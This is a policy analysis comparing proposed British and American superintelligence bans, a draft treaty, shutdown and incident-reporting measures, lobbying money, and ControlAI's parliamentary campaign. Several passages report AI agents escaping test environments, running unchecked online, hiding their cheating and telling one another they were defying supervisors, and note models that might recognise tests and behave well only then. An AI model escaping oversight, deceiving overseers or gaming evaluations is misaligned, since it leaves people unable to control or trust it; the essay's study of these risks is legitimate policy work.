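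*AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) says that OpenAI's escaped models operated unchecked on the internet for four days. Under the reporting bill, Congress might not hear of a similar incident until nine days after its discovery. The bill would help officials learn from one failure before the next, but they would need a much faster warning to order a shutdown in time.

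The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a federal testing programme. Legisletter's *S. 2938* explains that it would have to assess systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to get around human control. This definition is about as vague as the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, but the vagueness does less harm because a developer wrongly covered by it would face a test instead of prison.

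### Which definition would catch a model that already exists?

A frontier model of late 2026 that is strong at software and hacking might complete many programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, but still fail most half-day research assignments. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a British minister's statement to Parliament, cites AISI's finding that the length of hacking tasks such models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

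| Text | Test for superintelligence | Would it catch this model? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, early summary | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Probably |
| Sanders and Casar, released bill | Beats people in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Depends on which people |
| British bill | Can seriously damage national security by overcoming the authorities | Probably not, but a prosecutor could argue it |
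| British shutdown amendment | Can compromise national security, escape oversight and upend international stability | No |

The American result depends on what "human cognitive performance" means. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials test the model on 100 kinds of task. It beats the average adult at 80 of them, equals or beats an experienced professional at 60, and beats the professional at 40. Under the early wording, the model is a superintelligence whether it is compared with the average adult or the professional, while under the later wording it is one only when compared with the average adult. It is far from a superintelligence in the usual sense, which requires beating people by a wide margin at nearly everything.

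The scope of the British definition depends on what "circumvent" means. A model that breaks into the electricity network without the police being able to trace it has arguably circumvented them, and it could do serious damage. English courts usually interpret a word in a list in light of its neighbours, so next to "neutralise" and "render ineffective", "circumvent" probably means something closer to defeating the police than evading them. But the definition doesn't require the model to act on its own, although the bill does require this for precursor skills. A hacking tool that was dangerous only in the hands of a hostile government might therefore qualify as a superintelligence.

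The shutdown amendment is the hardest to satisfy because all three of its conditions must be met. For example, the agents that escaped from tests in summer 2026 evaded human oversight for a time, but they didn't upend international stability.

The British government has treated the lack of an agreed definition as a reason for caution. In a ministerial answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Lloyd (2025) acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but accepted that it could be developed. The drafters have dealt with the problem in different ways, each with a drawback. A definition based on power describes what people fear, but nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the army. One based on cognitive performance is easier to test but catches harmless systems along with dangerous ones. Officials can measure computation quite precisely, but nobody knows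 how much of it is dangerous.

### Why the precursor rules reach further

The hacking model probably isn't a superintelligence under the British bill, but building a better version of it could still be a crime with a maximum sentence of life in prison. The bill treats any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill as designed to facilitate superintelligence. For example, a company that trained a model to find weaknesses in its customers' computer systems would be improving the model's ability to break into them, even if the customers had asked for the test.

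The same applies to less alarming products. "Financial resource acquisition" includes the ability to run a revenue-earning business independently and to buy services with the proceeds. An AI agent that managed an online shop could meet that description, and an engineer who made it better at the job would be improving a precursor skill. Under the bill, it would be no defence that she meant to "produce benefits of any kind". Requiring that the improvement also make the system dangerous would exclude many of these cases.

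The precautions would also require developers to manage abilities that might improve a precursor skill, even if they are not precursor skills themselves. General programming ability is one example, since a model that understands software well can find flaws in it. A minister who applied this requirement strictly could restrict progress in programming, these models' most commercially useful ability.

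The proposed law addresses some of this by requiring precautions to be proportionate to the risk. Before imposing them, the Home Secretary must publicly identify the threat they address, explain how each would reduce it and show that they restrict nothing unnecessarily. These are good safeguards for the regulations, but they don't narrow the main criminal offence.

The ban on automating AI research would affect companies most directly. It applies only when an AI shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each material stage. OpenAI's "research intern", which works under human direction, might therefore be legal. The company's planned automated researcher probably wouldn't be, unless someone signed off on each stage, but the bill doesn't say that this approval must be more than a formality. The ban also covers the design of evaluation methods and makes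 no exception for safety, so researchers who let an AI design its own tests for deception could commit the same crime as a company trying to start runaway self-improvement.

The American bill has a similar problem. Roll Call reports that it also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign that regulators should watch for, which would be a much milder rule than a ban.

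Current models can clearly deceive. Axios reports that OpenAI's escaped agents tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors answer that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Developers have greatly reduced how often some models cheat, but removing the ability to deceive would be harder, because any system that understands what a person believes can also work out how to mislead them.

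These rules are broad partly because a ban that applied only to a finished superintelligence would come too late. Any ban that works therefore has to cover some useful technology. But a legislator who votes to ban superintelligence should know that the restrictions would affect existing products first.

### Development elsewhere

None of the national bills covers work done entirely abroad. The British bill applies if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps takes place in Britain, so researchers in London could avoid it by moving abroad, but not just by renting a data centre there.

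If premise 3 is right, a superintelligence in Nevada would be just as dangerous to Britain as one developed in Britain, which Sobel told Parliament would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The direct benefit of a British ban is therefore small, and the case for it rests mostly on ControlAI's hope that it would lead to a treaty. To address the international side of the problem, the bill would require ministerial meetings on it every six months and regular rehearsals for the possibility that another country builds a superintelligence.

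An American ban would do more, because most of the leading companies are American. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. An agreement between the United States and China that did not bind other countries might gain a couple of years. The estimates of people who want a halt therefore imply that neither national bill would be enough without a wider agreement.

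Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. He also said that relying on companies' voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair reason to make rules compulsory, but it doesn't answer the objection about foreign competitors. The bill addresses that objection by requiring the government to pursue agreements abroad and use tools such as export controls.

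Browne (2026), the former British defence secretary, thinks all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence, because it would end every state's sovereignty. Each government would still want proof that the others were complying.

### Secret projects and cheaper training

The difficulty of cheating depends on the size of the training run. The estimates below use the same H100 speed as before and the 2025 price.

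| Secret training run | Chips needed to finish in six months | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations (MIRI's limit) | About 130 | $4 million |
| 10^25 operations (threshold for the American pause) | About 1,300 | $40 million |
| 10^26 operations | About 13,000 | $400 million |

A determined state could probably hide 130 chips in an ordinary office building, so inspectors would miss some violations of MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. But a training run slightly above the limit would produce a model weaker than the best ones already available. A violator would have to exceed the limit many times over to gain much, and a project of that size is far easier to find. This safety margin is a better argument for the low limit than any claim that a 10^24 FLOP training run is itself dangerous.

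But the margin shrinks every year as researchers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. If training a dangerous system would take C operations today, the limit is L, and the requirement falls by a factor of k each year, the system could be trained within the limit after log(C/L) / log(k) years. Suppose C is 10^27, which is only a guess.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years until it fits under 10^24 | Years until it fits under 10^25 |
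|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 3 | 2 |
| Threefold | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| By a factor of 1.5 | 17 | 11.4 |

Lowering the limit on computation from 10^25 to 10^24 gains about two years if the computation required falls threefold each year. Slowing that decline to a factor of 1.5 a year gains more than ten years under MIRI's limit. Restrictions on research, which would slow the decline, therefore matter more in the long run than the exact limit on computation.

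Limits on algorithm research are also the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but a better algorithm may exist only in a notebook or in someone's memory. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but admit that better AI or new ways of developing it could make the agreement less effective. They treat this as a reason to hurry, which is sensible if a treaty is the right policy. A treaty signed in ten years might therefore need to be much more intrusive than the one they drafted.

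### Lost benefits and state power

Supporters of a ban often say it would leave useful AI alone. Casar said the American bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he hoped the technology would lead to medical breakthroughs. The treaty would preserve access to existing models but strictly limit new ones. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two downloadable models from 2025, took about four and five times as much computation to train as the treaty would allow. Better algorithms would let developers do more within the limit, but the treaty would also restrict research on them.

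Scher and colleagues also concede that America would give up its technological lead and that inspections might leak sensitive information. They think the danger of authoritarian rule is smaller under their agreement than on the present course, where AI could give a few people extreme power through surveillance and propaganda. That is plausible, but a body able to inspect the world's data centres for decades would also attract people who wanted to use it for other purposes. The United States and China would run it, and countries that disliked their decisions would initially have little say.

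In Britain, most of the new power would go to the Home Secretary. Parliament would have to approve any new precursor skill or accelerant, but a new precursor resource would take effect unless Parliament voted to reject it. The Home Secretary could renew an emergency order every six months by reviewing it and giving Parliament her reasons, without a vote or a judge's approval. She would have to consider whether a milder measure would do. The draft creates no special right of appeal, so a company would have to challenge the order through the ordinary courts. Requiring a judge to confirm each order within a few weeks would make abuse harder and add little delay.

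The bill's bans also bind the Crown. This guards against an important abuse, in which ministers forbid companies to build superintelligence and then have the intelligence services build it.

### People who accept the danger and decline the ban

Not everyone who agrees about the risk supports these bills. Roll Call quotes Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously". But he didn't endorse their ban, and said a "more measured approach" was necessary. Earlier that month he had called for a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi to end the competition. His position is consistent if he believes that a ban without such a deal would mostly disadvantage the country that adopted it.

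Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, objects instead to a ban that is permanent and unilateral. He is a longtime critic of the AI industry who would consider a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, and has wanted a federal AI agency since at least 2023. Congress could repeal a permanent ban, but people who wanted to resume development would have to win a vote, even if researchers had already solved the control problem.

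Some supporters of the bill argue for a less permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks the present course will most likely end in an existential catastrophe, said that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A conditional ban like the one the Future of Life Institute wants would fit that view better.

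Governments can regulate AI without banning superintelligence. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, finds that Britain lacks, among other things, a legal power for officials to examine models, independent verification of safety claims, compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous activity. It also covers the training and internal use of AI, where a company's most capable models may operate for months before the public sees them. Rules on these subjects would be useful whether or not superintelligence is near. The British government will not support Sobel's bill, but it is exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

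Sobel wants both kinds of measure. In an article for PoliticsHome, he called a kill switch necessary but "not without its limits", because it doesn't settle what to do about systems more capable than the people guarding them. He is right that a switch is little use once a system has copied itself elsewhere. But if dangerous systems show useful warning signs first, shutdown powers and incident reports could prevent much of the harm while being far less burdensome than a ban.

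| Measure | Premises it relies on most | What it would fail to stop |
|---|---|---|
| British superintelligence bill | 2 and 3, plus the hope that other countries follow | Development wholly outside Britain |
| Sanders and Casar bill | 1, 2 and 3 | Development abroad |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 1 to 4 | Small secret projects, once training is cheap enough |
| British shutdown amendment | 2, if the failure is visible in time | A system running in another country |
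| AI Kill Switch Act | 2, if the failure is visible in time | Copies outside the company's control |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 2, if small failures come first | A first failure that is already irreversible |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | 2, if tests can reveal the danger | A model that recognises the test and behaves well |

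## The objections that the warnings are self-interested or distract from present harms

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance by obtaining rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sacks blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging startups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

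Even if Sacks is right, all five premises could still be true, since a company can profit from a real danger. But his accusation affects whom legislators believe.

### Who would gain from the warnings

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, had made a similar charge in 2023 in defence of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download. He said that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with free models. Yann LeCun, whose employer Meta was then publishing its models, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Altman had asked the US Senate that May to create an agency to license the most capable models.

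In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen compared the campaign to Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was wrong, while bootleggers profited from selling it illegally. In his view, most of the people warning about AI are sincere, but a few executives stand to gain a protected market.

If companies were using the warnings this way, they would ask for rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. A licensing system could do that. A legal duty to be able to shut a model down could too, because a developer that has published its model cannot recall the copies, while OpenAI and Anthropic can switch off models on servers they control. But the theory does not explain a prohibition well, because MIRI's limit on computation would stop the leading companies from training anything like their current models. The theory also fits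 poorly with California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic endorsed, which puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei publicly rebutted Sacks's charge, and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Some academic critics suspect that companies warn of extinction simply because calling a product powerful enough to end the world is good advertising. This would explain why a company might give such warnings and still oppose regulation. Altman signed the 2023 extinction statement, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later became one of the largest donors to the campaign against strict AI rules.

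### The donors behind the advocates

Another accusation is that a small group of wealthy donors with a shared ideology has made a fringe concern look like a consensus. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon's money came largely from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats preventing AI catastrophe as a leading priority.

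The same foundation started CSET, the Georgetown centre, with $55 million in 2019. Helen Toner, who testified to Congress in 2025, had worked at the foundation before joining CSET. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that a family of related ideologies, including effective altruism, drives both the race to build AGI and the warnings about it. They trace those ideologies back to eugenics.

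The grants are real and mostly public. They show that several organisations making the same argument to the same legislator may not have reached it independently. They don't show that anyone changed their mind for money, because donors usually pick people who already agree with them. A shared donor also explains little about views in the wider field. AI Impacts, which ran the large 2023 survey, has taken Open Philanthropy money, but its respondents came from across the field, and anyone can read the questions.

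### The money in the 2026 elections

Opponents of strict regulation have rich donors as well. Their main campaign group is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. By the end of March 2026 its main committee had raised $75.54 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given $12.5 million each. Together, the four supplied 99% of the total. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network claimed a total of over $140 million, including its affiliates.

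A rival network called Public First campaigns for stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit with ties to the network's super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge (2026) adds in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. That condition has limited effect if the donation frees other donors' money for campaigning.

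White (2026) calculated in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* that AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Of that, $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. The table combines figures from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) and *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

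| Race | Main spending by the two networks and their allies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and an allied group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
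| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

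The New York primary was by far the most expensive of these fights, and the side that wanted more regulation outspent its opponents by nearly two to one. Bores had co-written the state's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, and Leading the Future helped to defeat him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

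The November results are poor evidence of what voters think about AI regulation. Democrats won Senate seats in Iowa, Kansas, Maine and Texas, and both networks backed Republicans who lost. The losses also don't prove that the money had no influence. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left. White argues that money in such seats is meant to buy or reward loyalty, not to change the outcome. A candidate who was sure to win may still remember who helped when Congress votes on whether to override state AI laws. Altman, by contrast, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

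### What a motive can tell a legislator

A witness's motive matters when a legislator has to take the witness's word. She doesn't need to know the motive behind an argument about training algorithms or game theory if she can have someone check it, because who pays for the argument doesn't affect whether it is sound.

Suppose a policymaker gives a claim a 10% chance of being true. A disinterested expert would warn her 80% of the time if it were true and 10% if it were false, so hearing the warning should raise her estimate to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. An executive who gains from alarm might warn her 95% of the time if the claim were true and 80% if it were false, so his warning should raise her estimate only to about 12%. His warning is still weak evidence for the claim, so people are mistaken when they treat an exposed motive as a refutation.

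The same arithmetic applies to donor networks. A second disinterested expert who reached the same view independently would raise her estimate from 47% to 88%, but one who was only repeating the first expert should leave it at 47%.

Policymakers should discount self-interested claims most heavily when outsiders can't examine them. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, so outsiders can't check it. They can't check executives' private forecasts either. An investor's assurance to a committee that the danger is imaginary deserves the same discount, since the investor gains if the committee does nothing. Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. For example, OpenAI published figures showing that its agents fail most half-day research tasks, which doesn't help it sell them. Legislators can also ask witnesses to disclose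 their funding and to let an independent evaluator see the evidence they rely on.

### The charge of distraction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and flooding the internet with synthetic media. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed the point in Scientific American later that year, with examples such as wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, warned that the focus on hypothetical harms moves money and legislative attention away from existing ones.

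Part of this criticism is that if people see the danger as a machine that escapes, they may forget the responsibility of the company that sold a faulty system and the police force that bought it.

The objection has support outside the academic left. A *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* paraphrases the committee as also accepting that catastrophic risks "cannot be ruled out". Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said in 2023 that speculative predictions should not crowd out nearer challenges. Meta had its own reasons to prefer a focus on nearer challenges, so the distraction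 objection can be as self-interested as the warnings.

Calling the warnings a distraction also assumes an answer to the main question, which is how serious the risk is. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction could as easily complain that biased hiring software distracts from it. Still, whether talk of extinction reduces attention to other harms is a factual question. One version of the claim is that such talk increases hype and investment, which leads people to neglect present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers each of these steps separately. Investment did rise, but ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the alarm. Even if the alarm did attract investors, that wouldn't necessarily make anyone neglect present harms.

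### The experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect individual readers. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They recruited through the survey platform Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. One group read five news items about AI as an existential threat, other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were based on real ones, and ChatGPT rewrote them all in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content differed.

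The table shows how reading about existential threats changed people's ratings, compared with the control group. The values in brackets are the probabilities that differences this large would arise by chance, corrected for the many hypotheses tested.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | Not comparable | +0.25 (0.01) |
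| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | Not comparable | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

The warnings made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more likely to think AI could cause immediate harm. Only the fall in perceived impact in Study 2 favours the critics. It narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. The simple average of the two studies' results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. People in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

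This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes readers stop caring about discrimination or job loss. It doesn't show the effect of months of alarming coverage, because people answered straight after reading five short items. It also doesn't settle Buolamwini's point about legislatures, because even if people can worry about two things at once, a committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend the same day on facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise concludes that the experiments leave open questions about agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention.

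The actions of governments and funders in 2023, when talk of extinction first became prominent, are mixed evidence on whether it distracts from present harms. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as the safety of advanced models. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League about $440,000 a year from that August, up from about $110,000 a year under a 2021 grant. At the British AI Safety Summit in November, however, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential danger, and the other dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. In 2025 the British government said that its renamed AI Security Institute would not focus on bias. That decision supports the critics' fear about institutions, although the institute's new remit prioritised national security and crime rather than extinction.

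### Measures that would serve both concerns

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from present systems can make existential dangers worse. If so, people worried about either have a reason to reduce the present harms. Job loss is one example, since the gradual route to disempowerment begins with people losing their economic importance.

Incident reporting is the most popular proposal for addressing both present harms and the risks of superintelligence, but whether it would do both depends on what counts as an incident. A developer could comply fully with Moran's American bill and never report that a hiring tool had rejected qualified women, unless the law defined that as a safety incident. Many such tools come from small firms that have never trained a frontier model, so a rule for frontier developers wouldn't apply to them.

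Access for outside investigators can help them find both bias and hidden objectives. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors asked for laws that make companies document and disclose their training data, which would help researchers trace bias. Similar access helped the teams looking for a hidden objective in the experiment by Marks and colleagues. Protection for whistleblowers would also help an employee who had seen either kind of problem.

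Other measures address only one set of concerns. A ban on police use of facial recognition would do nothing about superintelligence. MIRI's cap on training would slow the arrival of systems that replace more workers, but today's models, which are already good enough for fraud, would keep running.

Concerns about present harms and loss of control sometimes conflict. Researchers who study bias benefit from models they can download and inspect, while people who fear loss of control want developers to publish fewer powerful models, because nobody can recall a model once it is published.

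Advocates also have to choose what to campaign on. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, whereas warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting mobilisation. In November 2026, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, so opposition to AI can win votes without any mention of superintelligence. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that different fears about AI usually reinforce each other. But a legislator who joins because of job losses has not accepted that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, and she may leave once a bill protects the jobs.

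## How the case has been put to legislators

In Britain, ControlAI bet that politicians would respond to a warning about extinction. It put the word in the first sentence of the statement it asked them to sign, although staffers and MPs who saw an early version said nobody would sign it. By 5 May 2026, the statement had 125 signatures.

### ControlAI's British campaign

The campaign follows a fixed sequence. Staff write to politicians they have never met, brief those who agree to a meeting, and ask them to sign. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly and to act in Parliament, for instance by requesting a debate or proposing an amendment.

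Most of the published figures come from an assessment co-written by lgonza on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The assessment is not fully independent, because its writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and whose founders include ControlAI staff. ControlAI also supplied data and commented on the draft. The writers disclose all this and invite criticism.

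| Stage | ControlAI's results from December 2024 to 5 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cold outreach | Began with no contacts in Parliament |
| Briefing | More than 160 meetings, including one with the Prime Minister's office |
| Signature | 125 signatories: 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures |
| Parliamentary action | Two debates in the Lords and an amendment to a government bill |

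About three people did this work full-time. Of the politicians who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI, 48.5% later signed. That rate is high, but it covers only politicians who agreed to meet, and they were probably more receptive than those who ignored the email. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so more than 40 others probably came from people who signed by email or had made up their minds beforehand. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians over 10,000 emails, which directly produced only about 5 to 10 signatures.

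The statement is easier to sign than the staffers feared. Its sentence about extinction only reports what experts have said, so it is true whatever the signatory thinks of the risk. Signatories also call for binding regulation, which Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP can sign without opposing her party.

The assessment calls the campaign among the fastest and most resource-efficient it found in recent British politics, but that depends on who is counted. The table below uses the assessment's figures, counting only MPs and taking the midpoint of each range for staff.

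| Campaign | MPs | Months | MPs per month | MPs per year of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 | 2.9 | 12 |
| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill) | 192 | 66 | 2.9 | 23 |
| People's Pledge (a referendum on the EU) | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 22 |
| The Big Ask (a climate change law) | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 8 |

By this measure ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour, and its lead in the assessment comes from peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Its pace would be somewhat slower if counted from its first briefings, which ControlAI dates to September 2024, three months before the assessment starts counting. But the other three campaigns began with issues that MPs already knew well. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. Winning over about 7% of the House of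 Commons from that starting point is a considerable achievement.

ControlAI can take credit for most of the signatures, because it wrote the statement and asked people to sign it. It also drafted the superintelligence bill and helped Alex Sobel with the shutdown amendment that he and 11 co-sponsors from three parties put forward on 18 March 2026. Its effect on what politicians say is harder to measure. Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare for the January debate, but he had spoken on the subject two years earlier, before the campaign began. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025, thanked PauseAI.

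The campaign has had much less access to ministers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. lgonza acknowledges that these meetings don't prove undue influence. Backbenchers can sign statements and make speeches, but access to ministers still matters because they control most of what becomes law.

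### What MPs and peers argued

The Commons debate took place on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a secondary chamber where MPs cannot vote on the topic. The transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025) contains speeches by 16 people. Mohamed devoted much of his speech to loss of control, but asked only for an AI bill and perhaps a dedicated committee. Only Ben Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, called for a ban on superintelligence. Most of the others focused on present harms such as deepfakes, scams, biased algorithms and chatbots that give dangerous advice.

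In the Lords debate on 8 January 2026, Fairfax asked the government how it would keep advanced AI controllable, citing a warning from the head of MI5. He wanted Britain to prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil and to champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Goldsmith supported a prohibition that would last until people knew how to control the technology. Baroness Cass, a crossbench peer, agreed with almost everything Fairfax said but thought he was too optimistic in allowing five years to act. Several others asked for legislation but not a ban.

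Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives in the Commons, objected that it was "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to expect hostile states to obey international rules on AI. He wanted Britain to develop its own capabilities quickly, particularly for defence. Lake had already said that a prohibition would have to include the United States and China, but he didn't explain how anyone would verify it. Goldsmith came closer to an answer in January, when he pointed out that advanced AI depends on chips made with a small number of highly specialised machines, so governments can monitor and control the supply. But a country that already has the chips could still use them in secret.

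Another objection was that the law should regulate how AI is used rather than the technology itself. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, said that regulating AI as a technology was like regulating the wheel instead of the car. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, agreed that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use", where existing laws on data protection, discrimination and competition already apply. Lord Leong gave the same answer for the government in the Lords. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether this gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Leong replied that AI has several layers, from infrastructure to models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate.

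Regulation at the point of use works well for a hiring tool, because the harm occurs when an employer uses it, but it works badly for the danger Fairfax described, because a system could escape while its developer was still testing it. Six months after the debate, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped during testing. No employer, bank or hospital was using them at the time, so laws aimed at those users would not have helped.

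Baroness Bennett of the Green Party questioned whether AI would reach superintelligence, saying that a growing number of experts doubt language models can reach human-level intelligence without some kind of body. She was more worried that Britain would come to rely on AI for services such as flood warnings, which would fail in a power cut. That concern holds whether or not superintelligence is possible. Her doubt about embodiment is weaker as a reason not to act, because AI systems without bodies have already broken into other organisations' computers.

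Baroness Harding, a Conservative, proposed an inquiry into AI like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led between 1982 and 1984 on what limits society should set on research with human embryos. Harding wanted it because AISI studies what models can do, not what people should allow them to do, and she wanted it to include philosophers and social scientists as well as engineers. Warnock's committee recommended that scientists stop research on an embryo after 14 days, at a time when they could keep one alive for only a couple of days, and the rule has lasted for 40 years.

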